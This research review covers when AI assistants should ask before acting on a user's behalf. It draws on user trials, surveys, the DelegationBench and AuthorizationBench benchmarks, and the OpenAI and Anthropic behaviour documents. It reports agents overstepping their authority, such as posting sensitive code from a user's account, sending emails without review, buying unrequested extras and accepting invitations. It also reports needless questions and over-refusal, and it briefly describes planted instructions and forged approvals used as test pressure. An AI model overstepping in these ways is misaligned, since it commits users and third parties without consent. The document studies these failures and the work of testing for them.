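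Yan first assigned people to the designs at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules group alone. The extra recruitment doesn't seem to have produced the result, since the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, among the 94 people from the random stage.

### Rules for money and for messages

Two of the four categories, spending money and sending or publishing, can commit the user to other people. In each, 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Yan's totals imply that, of the other four, three chose "never" and one chose "allow" for spending money, while two chose each for sending or publishing. So only 3 of these 70 rules gave the assistant standing authority. More participants forbade the assistant to read private information, with 10 of 35 choosing "never".

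Only three users chose "never" for spending money, and they lost their 6 a.m. ride to the airport. Two chose "never" for sending messages, which blocked the reply to the dinner host, a message to a roommate and a meeting invitation to a colleague, all of which were part of the assigned tasks.

| Overreach action | Approved when asked about each action | Approved under model review | Approved under an "ask" rule |
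|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |

Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which costs nothing and creates no obligation. The two purchases were real but small commitments. None of the seven overreach actions promised anything to a particular person. The reply to the dinner host did make such a promise, but it was part of the assigned work, and the reviewing model allowed it without a question. The trial is therefore better evidence about unrequested purchases than about an assistant accepting a dinner invitation without being told to.

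### Having a preference and settling a decision

Across all four categories, participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Yan explains this by distinguishing between having a preference and deciding in advance. Users who choose "ask" want to be consulted, but they leave the decision for later, when they may be tired or in a hurry.

Participants chose "ask" partly because the categories were broad. Before the simulated day, they had answered two questions about each category. For money, one question was about a small fee the assistant needed to pay to finish a task, and the other was about an optional extra the user had not requested. Someone might answer "do it automatically" for the fee and "never" for the extra, but a single rule for spending money can't express both. When a participant's two answers differed, the rule was "ask" in 53 of 66 cases.

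Broad categories don't explain everything, though. In 22 cases, a participant had answered "do it automatically" twice or "never" twice, but the participant chose the matching rule in only 11 of them. Even people with a firm and consistent preference often kept the decision open, and they had some reason to, since they didn't know what would come up that day.

Leaving the decision open often changed the outcome. Participants with "ask" rules later faced 56 overreach actions of a kind they had earlier answered "never" to, and they approved 24 of them. Seventeen of the 35 participants approved at least one. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, because a specific purchase, such as a $12 insurance policy, is easier to judge than "an optional add-on". Others may have approved the action without much thought.

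Narrower rules could settle more cases in advance. Dana might tell her assistant to pay up to $40 for anything she has requested and never to buy extras. Yan suggests that software could propose such rules after seeing a user's repeated answers, which would require it to predict what the user would permit. Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, but only for reversible actions, which rules it out for most messages.

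Even a narrow rule may not fit every purchase. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people to act as shoppers and decide how far an agent could go with a clothing item or hotel booking. In the most favourable cases, the item suited the shopper, the product information answered her main concern, the price was normal and she could return or cancel it. Participants still refused to let the agent buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgements, nearly always because they wanted to confirm first. They also disagreed a good deal with one another, so a default that suits one shopper may annoy another. Two participants were researchers on the project, but the results were similar without them.

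Rules also need software to recognise which actions they cover. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort an assistant's tools into these categories. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% that it should have allowed. The trial avoided such errors by using categories that a researcher had checked by hand, so the rules would probably protect people less well in practice.

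### Whether an approved extra is overreach

Yan counts the lounge pass as overreach even if the participant pressed "Allow", because it was not part of the assigned task. Under agency law, that click would normally give the assistant actual authority, so the user would owe the $25. Offering a traveller a lounge pass may also just be helpful.

The lower blocking rate therefore doesn't prove that people ended up with things they didn't want. But their approval is weak evidence that they wanted those things, since nobody was spending real money or waiting for a real flight. Participants felt in control under all three designs, and none of their ratings differed reliably between standing rules and the other two.

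Asking people afterwards would be a better test. At the end of the session, participants reviewed the actions that had gone ahead and could mark each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". These answers could have shown which extra actions people welcomed and which they regretted, but Yan's paper does not report them.

### Approval without scrutiny

People who had to approve every action in Yan's trial approved about 94% of the assigned actions and 40% of the overreaching ones, so they were evidently reading the questions. But they answered only 18 questions, each written in plain language.

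Developers answer far more permission questions, and many are harder to read. Testers in Anthropic's coding study caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, while the company's automated check blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the permission request had not explained what the action would do. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a script called "setup.py" approves everything inside the script. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative requests drive people to allow everything.

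Plain language helps only if the question contains the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a user may need information that isn't part of the action she is approving. "Accept the Lees' invitation for Thursday?" is a clear question, but Dana may answer it wrongly if she doesn't know that her assistant accepted another dinner for Thursday an hour ago. The paper also summarises earlier research, which found that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate.

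In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its automated check would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's published tests cover coding, so they don't show how well the check would spot an unwanted promise in a polite email.

### What people say they want

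Surveys about automatic buying give very different figures, partly because they ask different questions. *Shopping with AI* (Wilson, 2026), a report from the polling company Ipsos, draws on answers from 7,954 people in 15 countries who had heard of AI tools. Nine percent had let AI buy things automatically, 24% would consider it and 52% would not. In China, 21% had done it, and 66% either had done it or would consider it.

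In a separate Ipsos poll of Americans in February 2026, 15% said they would give AI full autonomy to buy (the sample was 1,500 adults, according to Practical Ecommerce). YouGov found that 56% of Americans would not let an AI shop for them, and another 24% would insist on approving every transaction. Only 10% would allow purchases above $25 without approval.

By contrast, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a poll in which 69% of Americans would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction. The advertising and data agency Croud commissioned the poll and did not disclose a margin of error. The wording may account for much of the difference, since someone who would let an assistant reorder batteries but not choose a sofa could still say yes to "something". In the American Ipsos poll, 557 people said their consent would depend on the product or the price. Wilson reports that 48%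 of them set their limit below $50 and 8% set it at $250 or more.

These answers are fairly consistent with the rules in Yan's trial, since few people in either study wanted to let an assistant spend money without restrictions. The main difference is that more than half of YouGov's respondents rejected AI shopping outright, while only 3 of Yan's 35 participants forbade spending. Yan's participants had already been given an assistant and a trip to organise, which probably made a total ban seem less practical.

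People seem more willing to let AI handle their correspondence than their money. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various tasks they would want it to do, from none (0) to all (4). Travel and communication had the highest averages of nine areas of life, at 2.40 and 2.37. In a quarter of the answers about communication, respondents wanted AI to do the entire task.

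But someone can want an assistant to do all the work and still want to make the final decision. One participant wanted AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues regard this as a common pattern. Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept a right to review or decide, but the question was about how AI should do the task and did not mention approval. A designer who saw only the 2.37 might conclude that people want AI to answer their mail without asking them first.

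### Regret after delegation

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) comes closer than surveys and simulations to showing how people feel once an assistant has actually written to someone. In the study, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five tasks and rated each task on scales from 1 to 5. One task was to draft and send an email asking a professor for clarification. The others were to find a payment deadline, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit.

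OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 objected to the lack of a confirmation step. Their wish to be asked before it acted averaged 4.65 for this task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the others. Trust was lowest for this task, at 3.10. Yet the students rated the email's success fairly well, at 3.70, and most described its content as adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for people's regret over an unauthorised action that the agent carried out competently.

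The term fits some of the complaints better than others. Eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a schedule as a file without being asked. But the email task was to draft and send, and one student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the message. That student still wanted a chance to review it first, in case details needed adding or removing. OpenClaw had permission to send an email, but the students wanted to confirm the wording that would go out in their names.

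This helps explain why the assignment check, which the researchers had classed as the highest-stakes task, produced the least demand for approval. OpenClaw only identified the right file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues say the email drew a strong reaction because it was irreversible and visible to someone else, but they acknowledge that the two tasks differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

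The evidence for regret is also limited. The researchers inferred it from the students' written comments, not from direct ratings. Some of those comments answered a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which encourages complaints. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the email went to a test account. The researchers expect that emailing real professors would provoke stronger reactions, but a friendly reply might have made the missing preview seem unimportant.

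The students' objection resembles the loss of trust found in the survey about unapproved study sessions, except that these students had asked for the act they objected to. An assistant that treats "email the professor" as permission to send can reasonably claim authority, but it could avoid most of the regret by showing the draft first. If the student has read the draft and says "send it", a further question would be over-asking.

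## Two benchmarks of when assistants ask and when they overstep

The students who objected to OpenClaw's email didn't learn that it would send one without showing them a draft until it had done so. A developer can test for such behaviour beforehand with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Two benchmarks from October 2026 test whether models stay within their authority. In Pochampally's DelegationBench, models mostly judge an action proposed in a scenario. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, which gives agents whole tasks and checks whether they do anything their principal did not authorise.

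### One calendar edit under two instructions

Each of DelegationBench's 156 scenarios contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The benchmark includes 48 matched pairs of scenarios, with each pair meant to differ in a single feature. Twelve pairs test each of four features: request, stakes, reversibility and visibility to other people. Ten models answered every scenario five times. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios without seeing the models' answers.

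In one pair of scenarios, the proposed action moves a calendar event called Project Sync to 3 p.m. The user has asked for the move in the first scenario, but only for a report of tomorrow's conflicts in the second. Every model took the action in the first scenario and not in the second. Most of the annotators would have moved the meeting in both.

The models' answer is better here, because a human agent who is asked for a report has no authority to change anything. The user might prefer to move the other appointment, and if the meeting has other attendees, they would receive a new time that she never chose. The annotators' view is still reasonable, since a user who asks about conflicts probably wants to resolve them.

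The same disagreement appears across the 12 pairs of this kind. When the instruction no longer covered the act, the models' rate of acting fell by 78.3 to 100 percentage points, while the annotators' votes to act fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%. With three annotators and 12 pairs, that is a drop from 29 of 36 votes to 19, and one annotator accounts for seven of the ten lost votes. This is too little evidence to conclude that people in general don't mind unrequested acts.

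The other features had smaller effects. Making an act irreversible lowered the rate of acting by 16.7 to 63.3 points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes made no difference to one model and lowered another's rate by 65 points. These figures are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed.

Whether other people would see the result changed the models' decisions very little, from a fall of 16.7 points to a rise of 1.7. This doesn't necessarily mean that models would overlook the other people affected by a commitment, because the annotators' majority favoured acting in all 24 of these scenarios, with or without an audience. A model that held back because others would see the result would have been wrong by their standard, so the pairs can't show whether models would take an audience into account when it should change the decision.

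### A keyword rule that beat eight models

After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally also wrote a three-line rule to find out how much a good score proves. Under this rule, an assistant requests a fact if the text contains any of 15 phrases that suggest missing information. If it contains none, the assistant asks for permission when any of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction. Otherwise, it acts.

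This rule matched the annotators' majority in 69.1% of scenarios. The models scored between 50.6% and 73.4%, and eight of the ten scored lower than the rule. But its decision differed between the two versions in only 9 of the 48 pairs. It gave the same answer to both versions of the Project Sync request because it checks for risk words everywhere except in the instruction, which is the only part that differs. The models' rate of acting moved in the expected direction in 45.8% to 70.8% of pairs.

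An assistant can therefore get a high agreement score without noticing whether the user asked for the act. Matched pairs are a better check. *AgentAbstain* (2026), another benchmark, pairs each task on which the agent should act with one on which it should not, so an agent that always acts or always refuses fails half the tasks.

The scores also depend on how the tester words the question. When Pochampally put the same decisions to the models in five equivalent formats, the rate of acting shifted by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8, but by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

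### Messages, meetings and purchases

The scenarios that come closest to commitments involve calendars, messages, purchases and public posts. In a separate set of scenarios, Pochampally changed the context so that the same kind of act had serious consequences.

| Kind of scenario | Number of scenarios | Rate of acting, from the lowest model to the highest | Average fall when the context made the act consequential |
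|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 29 | 56.6% to 72.4% | 33 points |
| Messages | 27 | 51.1% to 63.7% | 1 point |
| Purchases | 27 | 12.6% to 77.0% | 10 points |
| Publishing and social media | 14 | 85.7% to 100% | 11 points |

The models differed most over purchases. One would have gone ahead in about an eighth of the trials and another in more than three quarters, so a user who changes models could get an assistant that is far more willing to spend money. The models differed much less over messages, but on average they treated a consequential email almost the same as a trivial one. A consequential context lowered the rate of going ahead with code changes by 94 points. Each figure in the last column comes from only four scenarios, and the email figure would also be small if nearly every model had acted, or nearly every model had asked, in all four.

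In each of four borderline scenarios, two about managing a calendar and two about trimming subscriptions, most annotators wanted the assistant to ask permission. The models asked in 4% and 44% of trials for the calendar scenarios, and in 40% and 64% for the subscription scenarios. Asking less often about the calendar is hard to defend if the entries are meetings, because moving a meeting takes up other people's time, while the user can usually restart a subscription by herself.

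### Judging an act and carrying it out

Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the matched-pair scenarios as tasks, with 15 simulated tools and the option of asking the user a question, instead of showing them an action to judge. All ten models asked for permission less often than they had when judging. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 32.5% to 20.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 19.2% to 15.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

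The gap could have more than one cause. The judging version lists "ask for permission" among four answers, while the task version never mentions permission. The judging version also states the exact act, such as a permanent deletion, so the model doesn't have to identify it. The experiment changed these things together, so it can't show which mattered.

Forgetting is probably not the whole explanation. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) describes a similar split in three models, which judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred to take it. Information about safety was still detectable inside the models while they were choosing. So a developer who gets a cautious answer when asking a model whether it should accept an invitation has learned little about what it will do when Mrs Lee's email arrives.

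Asking a question doesn't always settle whether the assistant may act, either. Pochampally answered 227 of the models' questions with the same approval, "Yes, go ahead with that action." This fully answered 120 of them, and the models then went ahead in 117 cases. The other questions asked about timing, offered alternatives or mixed a request for permission with a request for information. When the question was about timing, the models went ahead only a third of the time after this approval. In everyday use, the principal would have to deal with another message.

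### When the rule is in writing

Models did much better when they had a written rule to apply. Pochampally gave three models policies and all the relevant facts in the prompt. One policy, for example, let an assistant reschedule a meeting if every attendee was an employee, unless the meeting fell in a protected time slot. The models chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97.3% of the time, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. They never took an action that the policy reserved for the user, and apart from a few unusable answers, their only errors were unnecessary questions. In a separate study, models that asked for permission and were refused never took the refused action in 268 runs.

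This is good evidence about cases where standing authority is precise. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because an inbox doesn't come with a statement of who is an employee. Most users in Yan's trial also left such decisions open instead of writing a rule to settle them.

Simpler instructions help too, though less reliably. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, found that the agents asked a question in 78% of the cases where the user had asked to review first, and in 16% where the user had told them to act.

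### How 44 incidents became 286 tasks

AuthorizationBench starts from real failures. Zhang and colleagues collected 44 cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, from social media and forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each case into an authorization contract with three parts:

- the instruction, in the principal's own words
- the completion criteria, which define what counts as finishing the job
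- the out-of-authorization acts, which the agent could do but has no permission to do

A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion, and it oversteps if it includes at least one of the listed acts. An AI judge decides the two questions separately, so an agent can complete the task and still overstep.

In one task, the principal asked the agent to find out why her program wouldn't compile and let it consult an online forum. The agent posted a reply from her account that included sensitive code, then reported the correct fix. It completed the task, but she had given it permission only to read the forum, not to post there in her name.

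Another task shows that it can be hard to judge whether an agent has overstepped. The principal asks the agent to send the dates of her shows to a booking agent, and the forbidden act is sending the full export, which includes guest lists and venue access codes. In one run the agent sent the dates along with the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer thought it had exceeded the request, but the AI judge did not. The rule on incidental acts would probably cover the venue and city, because a date is of little use to a booking agent without a place, but it is more doubtful that the rule would cover the ticket tier.

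The researchers expanded 44 tasks to 286 by changing one aspect of a task at a time, either its setting, the consequences of the forbidden act, or the pressure that tempts the agent to overstep. The final set includes 34 tasks about online shopping and 26 about travel. Two annotators reviewed a sample of 35 tasks. One judged 94.3% of them well designed, and the other judged 100% well designed.

The agents worked in a simulated environment with email, shops and other services. They could always commit the forbidden act but never needed to. A language model played the principal and replied only when the agent contacted it. The principal agreed to anything within the instruction and refused anything on the forbidden list.

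### How often the agents overstepped

Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the programs that give a model tools and run it step by step. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Across the 24 combinations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

Agents sometimes completed a task but overstepped along the way, as happened in 19.1% of completed runs. An agent that stayed within bounds on one run could also overstep on another run of the same task. When the researchers repeated 30 tasks three times, 24.3% of task-agent pairs included at least one overstep.

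More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Users therefore can't assume that an assistant will be more careful about its authority when they select a higher reasoning effort.

The agents were not clearly more careful when overstepping would do direct harm. In 91 matched pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the act would damage safety or privacy and in 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference that chance could explain. In DelegationBench, where models judged proposed acts, most held back more as the stakes rose. Some of this contrast may come from the difference between judging an act and carrying it out, although the tasks also differed.

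Assistants overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under malicious instructions, at 23.5% against 17.6% in 87 matched pairs. The malicious instructions were planted texts containing an order to carry out the forbidden act or a forged approval for it. Developers train models to resist such texts, which may be why the rate was lower. The ordinary pressures included vague instructions, a tempting item next to the one the user meant, a permitted route that took more steps than the forbidden one, and a person without authority presenting the act as reasonable, urgent or socially expected. This last kind is the most likely to produce unwanted commitments, because people normally talk this way. Mrs Lee isn't attacking the assistant when she writes "You'll bring dessert, won't you?", but a polite reply could easily commit the user to bringing it.

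### Whether asking prevents overreach

Agents that consulted the principal before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort level and task setting. It is only an association, because the agents chose when to ask.

The adjustment did not account for differences between individual tasks, such as how obvious the boundary is. A plainly doubtful instruction may prompt the agent to ask a question and also make it more cautious, while a task with a hidden boundary may do neither.

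Another difficulty is that the agent often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs in which it both overstepped and asked a question, it asked only after overstepping, when the question could no longer prevent anything. Counting only earlier questions exaggerates the benefit of asking, because an agent that oversteps at its second step has had hardly any time to ask, while one that never oversteps has had the whole task. By that count, the agent went on to overstep in 99 of the 2,034 runs in which it asked without having already overstepped, or about 5%, against 25% of all other runs.

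Asking may also be less effective with people than with the simulated principal, which always answered and always refused the forbidden act. In Yan's trial, people who were asked about every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones.

The effect of questions on success is just as uncertain. The agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked more often on tasks that were already harder. Among runs of the same task, those with a question had better results than those without for four models and worse results for five. In one failure, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users named a year for which the website had no data.

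### Whose judgement, and which cases

DelegationBench's human labels come from three unpaid students with a background in AI. All three agreed on 79 of the 156 scenarios. Pochampally also compared each student with the other two on scenarios where those two agreed, and found that they matched 73.8% to 79.8% of the time. The best model's 73.4% is therefore close to what another student might have scored. The labels are a reasonable check on the models, but they don't show what most users want.

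AuthorizationBench has a different problem, since every task is based on a case in which something went wrong. Each task also includes pressure to overstep, and the environment is designed to leave the forbidden act possible. The data therefore don't support applying to everyday use the claim by Zhang and colleagues that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. The benchmark could also miss oversteps, because it counts only the acts listed in the contract and the runs were limited to five minutes and 35 turns.

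Both benchmarks use invented inboxes and shops, and a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, offer a partial remedy for coding agents. They cut off a real session partway through and had a language model continue it in the role of the user. A judge compared these continuations with other real sessions and picked the continuations as more realistic 42% of the time. The rate was 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios built from scratch.

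The models in both benchmarks may also be less careful than the newest ones. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to carry out requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for a named person. The search results showed one matching reservation but gave the total as two. Thirty-six earlier agents went ahead in 54% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never did. But when the search returned one match and gave no sign of another, the newest models acted at least 93% of the time. An assistant can't take account of a record that its tools don't reveal, so a fair test has to specify what those tools show.

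### Who represents the third party

Neither benchmark measures how the assistant's actions affect the other person, although such people are common in research on assistants. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of that research, lists 41 instances of people who communicated with a user through messages or actions from the user's assistant. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests how assistants deal with other people when arranging meetings and buying products, but it also leaves out those people's losses. It scores how much value the assistant captures for its principal and how carefully it proceeds. An assistant could do well on both measures by making a promise that the principal later breaks.

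*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In its test, a team's shared assistant promises one colleague, Alice, that it will, say, book a room or place an order. Someone later cancels the request. The scoring follows Singh's model of commitments, so the cancellation counts only if it comes from Alice or from someone whom she or the team's policy has authorised.

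The researchers score two opposite errors separately: dropping a promise when someone without the authority to cancel it says to, and carrying it out after a valid cancellation. Without a written policy, Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69% of runs where Alice, who had the authority to cancel it, had done so. Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model from the same family, never made that error, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs where another colleague, who lacked that authority, told it to. Testing only one kind of cancellation would have missed one of these errors. Adding a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel mostly fixed the larger model's error but did little to fix the smaller model's.

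In that test the assistant makes the promise itself, so there is no principal who later learns that she owes someone something. A test for commitments on a principal's behalf would need an assistant, a principal and a third person to whom the principal becomes obligated.

### A test for commitments to other people

Such a test could use sets of four matched scenarios that vary whether the principal authorised the commitment and whether the third party will act on it immediately.

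Suppose Mrs Lee writes, "Thursday at eight? I'll order the fish as soon as you say yes." In the authorised version, the principal has told her assistant to accept any evening the Lees suggest. In the unauthorised version, she has only asked it to find out which evenings suit them. The other two scenarios use the same instructions, but Mrs Lee says she won't shop until Thursday. Similar sets could cover rescheduled meetings, favours, deposits and claims about what someone else has agreed to do, such as Gaskell's claim about the Guardian.

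The test would run as follows:

1. A group of people read the instructions as if they were the principal and state which commitments they would allow without a question. The test reports their votes in full, so that a narrow majority doesn't become a right answer.
2. Another group read only the assistant's messages, as the Lees would, and state what they would expect and what they would do next. Like the restaurant that dealt with Tom, they can't see the private instruction.
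3. The assistant carries out the task with working mail, calendar and payment tools. Nothing in the prompt hints that the test is about permission.
4. A simulated principal answers questions immediately, after two hours or not at all, at random. A simulated Mrs Lee orders the fish when the second group would have ordered it.
5. In a random half of the runs, the software holds every outgoing message until the principal approves it. Comparing the two halves shows how much confirmation changes, which AuthorizationBench could not do.

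The test then needs three scores. The first, overreach, is the share of unauthorised runs in which the assistant makes a commitment, whether or not it turns out badly. An offer counts, because the Lees can accept it with one word. So does a lucky guess, such as accepting a Thursday that happens to be free. Lucky guesses are common. In the easier tasks of *EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026), models given incomplete or misleading instructions had not obtained the information they needed in 22.7% of their successful runs.

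Xu and colleagues measure over-asking about missing facts by counting the questions an assistant asks beyond the minimum the task requires. This measure extends easily to questions about permission. In the version of a task where the assistant is already authorised to act, the minimum is zero.

The effect on the third party is what the Lees lose compared with a run in which the assistant handled the same scenario correctly. It includes money and time they spend because of a promise the principal won't keep, and whatever they lose by waiting for an answer.

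Suppose the fish costs £40 and Mrs Lee can't return it. The fishmonger closes in an hour, and the same fish costs £6 more elsewhere. The principal takes two hours to answer questions. In the unauthorised version, she turns out to be away on Thursday.

| What the assistant does | Overreach in the unauthorised version | Needless questions in the authorised version | The Lees' loss, authorised version | The Lees' loss, unauthorised version |
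|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts at once | Yes | 0 | £0 | £40 |
| Always asks the principal first | No | 1 | £6 | £0 |
| Always accepts, but if it then finds a trip in the calendar, withdraws before Mrs Lee orders | Yes | 0 | £0 | £0 |
| Accepts if authorised, and otherwise asks | No | 0 | £0 | £0 |

The last two assistants cost the Lees the same amount, so a test that measured only harm would score them equally. But the third made a promise without authority and escaped the consequences because Mrs Lee was slow to order. The second never overstepped, yet its needless question cost the Lees £6. Questions can therefore harm the third party as well as annoy the principal, as they did when Electric Elves left colleagues waiting in a meeting room.

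The three scores should stay separate. In a combined score, an assistant could make up for the fish wasted at the Lees' expense by saving its user the inconvenience of a few questions.

An assistant should get only limited credit for telling its principal about a commitment afterwards. Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act if each assumption behind the act has been confirmed by the records, settled by the user's answer, or disclosed to the user while she can still undo the act. The last condition should be stricter for commitments, because undoing one in time depends on when the other person finds out. The principal can cancel dinner at any time, but cancelling saves the £40 only if Mrs Lee hears before she orders the fish. The test should therefore record when the correction reaches the third party, not when the assistant reports to its principal.

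Finding the commitments in a long exchange takes care. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that extracts promises about the future from an assistant's replies and determines whether the assistant could keep them. It covers promises to the user, such as a reminder that the assistant has no means of sending. By design, it excludes text written on the user's behalf, and it treats offers separately, so it would have to be extended to both to find commitments to other people. Its results matched human readers' judgments fairly well, but it flagged too many failures, so people should still read a sample of the messages.

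Tang and colleagues always report failures next to over-refusal, the share of feasible requests that the assistant declines. A test for commitments also needs to measure over-refusal, because an assistant that never gave a definite answer to an invitation would never overreach or ask a needless question, but it would also fail to accept invitations its principal wanted to accept.

Testing assistants on incidents like the Manchester catering order helps show how badly things can go. To estimate how often they go wrong, researchers would need to sample ordinary correspondence and have the assistant take over partway through, as Lim and Neo did with coding sessions. Those sessions were already public, but using private mail would require consent from both the user and the people who wrote to her.

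## Training an assistant when to ask

If a test shows that an assistant accepts invitations without authority, the developer has to decide what the assistant should do instead, then train it to do that. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how they want their models to behave, including how far a model may go with a task and how it should treat people other than its user.

### Scope, side effects and other people

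OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires an assistant to work within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, how much time, money and data it may use, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user tells the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists what it thinks she wants, including a hotel near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether this is right.

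The assistant may not go beyond the scope, even if that seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope must also expire, unlike the calendar instructions that Copilot users can approve and forget. But OpenAI warns against scopes so narrow that the user must confirm trivial acts, because she may start confirming everything out of habit. OpenAI added these rules in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the user's agreement to the scope can be "explicit or implicit", much like a human agent's actual authority. The notes on later updates, up to August 2026, list no change to these rules, though they mention unspecified small edits.

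Another rule is that the assistant should limit side effects, such as spending money and sending emails, to what the task needs. It should also prefer acts that are easy to reverse and avoid disrupting the user or other people. If a user is having trouble with a peer, the assistant can suggest what to write, but "in no circumstances" may it message the peer to resolve the matter by itself. OpenAI also gives an example of a commercial promise. A car dealer's sales bot may offer the deals in its catalogue, but it must refuse when a customer orders it to sell a car for $1.

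Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, relies more on judgement. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a programmer who asks it to fix one bug probably wants to hear about any others, but may not want Claude to fix them. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but asking more than necessary on simple tasks counts as a fault.

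The constitution distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude follows, from other people, whose interests it should still consider. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. It should treat instructions in an email as information, not as orders. So when Mrs Lee writes "You'll bring dessert, won't you?", Claude learns what she hopes for, but only the principal can tell it to say yes.

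### One unrequested acceptance

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to summarise the morning's email. Mrs Lee has invited her to dinner on Thursday. Dana's calendar is empty that evening, and she accepted the Lees' last three invitations. The assistant replies to Mrs Lee that Dana would love to come, then mentions the dinner in its summary.

This clearly breaks OpenAI's rules. Dana asked for a summary, which didn't require a reply, and the rules make no exception for an invitation just because she would probably enjoy the dinner. The assistant should have told her about the invitation and offered to answer it. Anthropic's document leads to the same conclusion, because the assistant interpreted "summarise" too liberally and made a decision that belonged to Dana. The reply may also have been dishonest. Claude should not deceive anyone it deals with, and the assistant told Mrs Lee how Dana felt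 about an invitation Dana hadn't seen.

The result would be less clear if Dana had written "deal with my email". Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant would have to decide whether this implicitly covers accepting invitations, and ask if it was unsure. Anthropic's approach might give the assistant more freedom to treat accepting a regular dinner with friends as a simple task.

OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for permitted tools, a time limit, a maximum cost and limits on each tool, plus free text. The assistant would use the same email tool to accept or decline Mrs Lee's invitation, and neither reply costs money. Unless the limits on the email tool mention invitations, only the free text could distinguish accepting from declining. A separate field for the promises an assistant may make would be useful.

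### How the documents shape a model

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to rank responses and to produce synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. To teach Claude about invitations, a developer could have a model write thousands of scenarios like Dana's and collect several responses to each. A model with the constitution in its prompt would rank responses that report the invitation above those that accept it, and training on these rankings would make Claude more likely to report invitations.

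OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how OpenAI's models behave. Models fall short of it partly because training takes time to catch up, can accidentally teach the wrong thing and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, if all the training scenarios involved invitations from strangers, an assistant might learn to be wary of strangers but still accept invitations from friends.

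Anthropic says it uses fewer strict rules because of the opposite risk, that Claude will apply a narrow lesson too broadly. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of requiring Claude to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. Claude might learn from this rule to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule to always ask before replying could plausibly have a similar effect.

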